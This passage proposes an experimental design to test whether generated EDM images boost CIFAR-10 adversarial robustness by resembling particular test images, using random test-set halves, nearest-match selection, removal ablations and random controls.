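Researchers could separate the two explanations by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into random halves, A and B, after removing the known duplicates. They would train one network on the 1% of generated images most similar to A, a second on the 1% most similar to B, and a third on a random 1%, then test all three on both halves. If the selected images are good training images in general, the first two networks should perform equally well as each other on each half, and both may beat the third. If the selected images help because they match particular test images, each of the first two networks should beat the other on the half used to select its training images. With about 5,000 images per half, the sampling error is around 0.4 points for clean accuracy and 0.7 for robust accuracy, so an advantage of 2 points or more would be clear.

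This would still test only the selected 1%. To find out whether the published gains depend on close matches, researchers would also have to remove the generated images closest to A from the full set and train on the rest. A control network would train on the full set minus the same number of randomly chosen images. If accuracy on A falls and accuracy on B does not, Pan and colleagues are right about the full set. Researchers could also train standard networks on the same reduced sets and measure their clean accuracy to see whether the clean-accuracy gap changes. The EDM images are public, so most of the work would be adversarial training.
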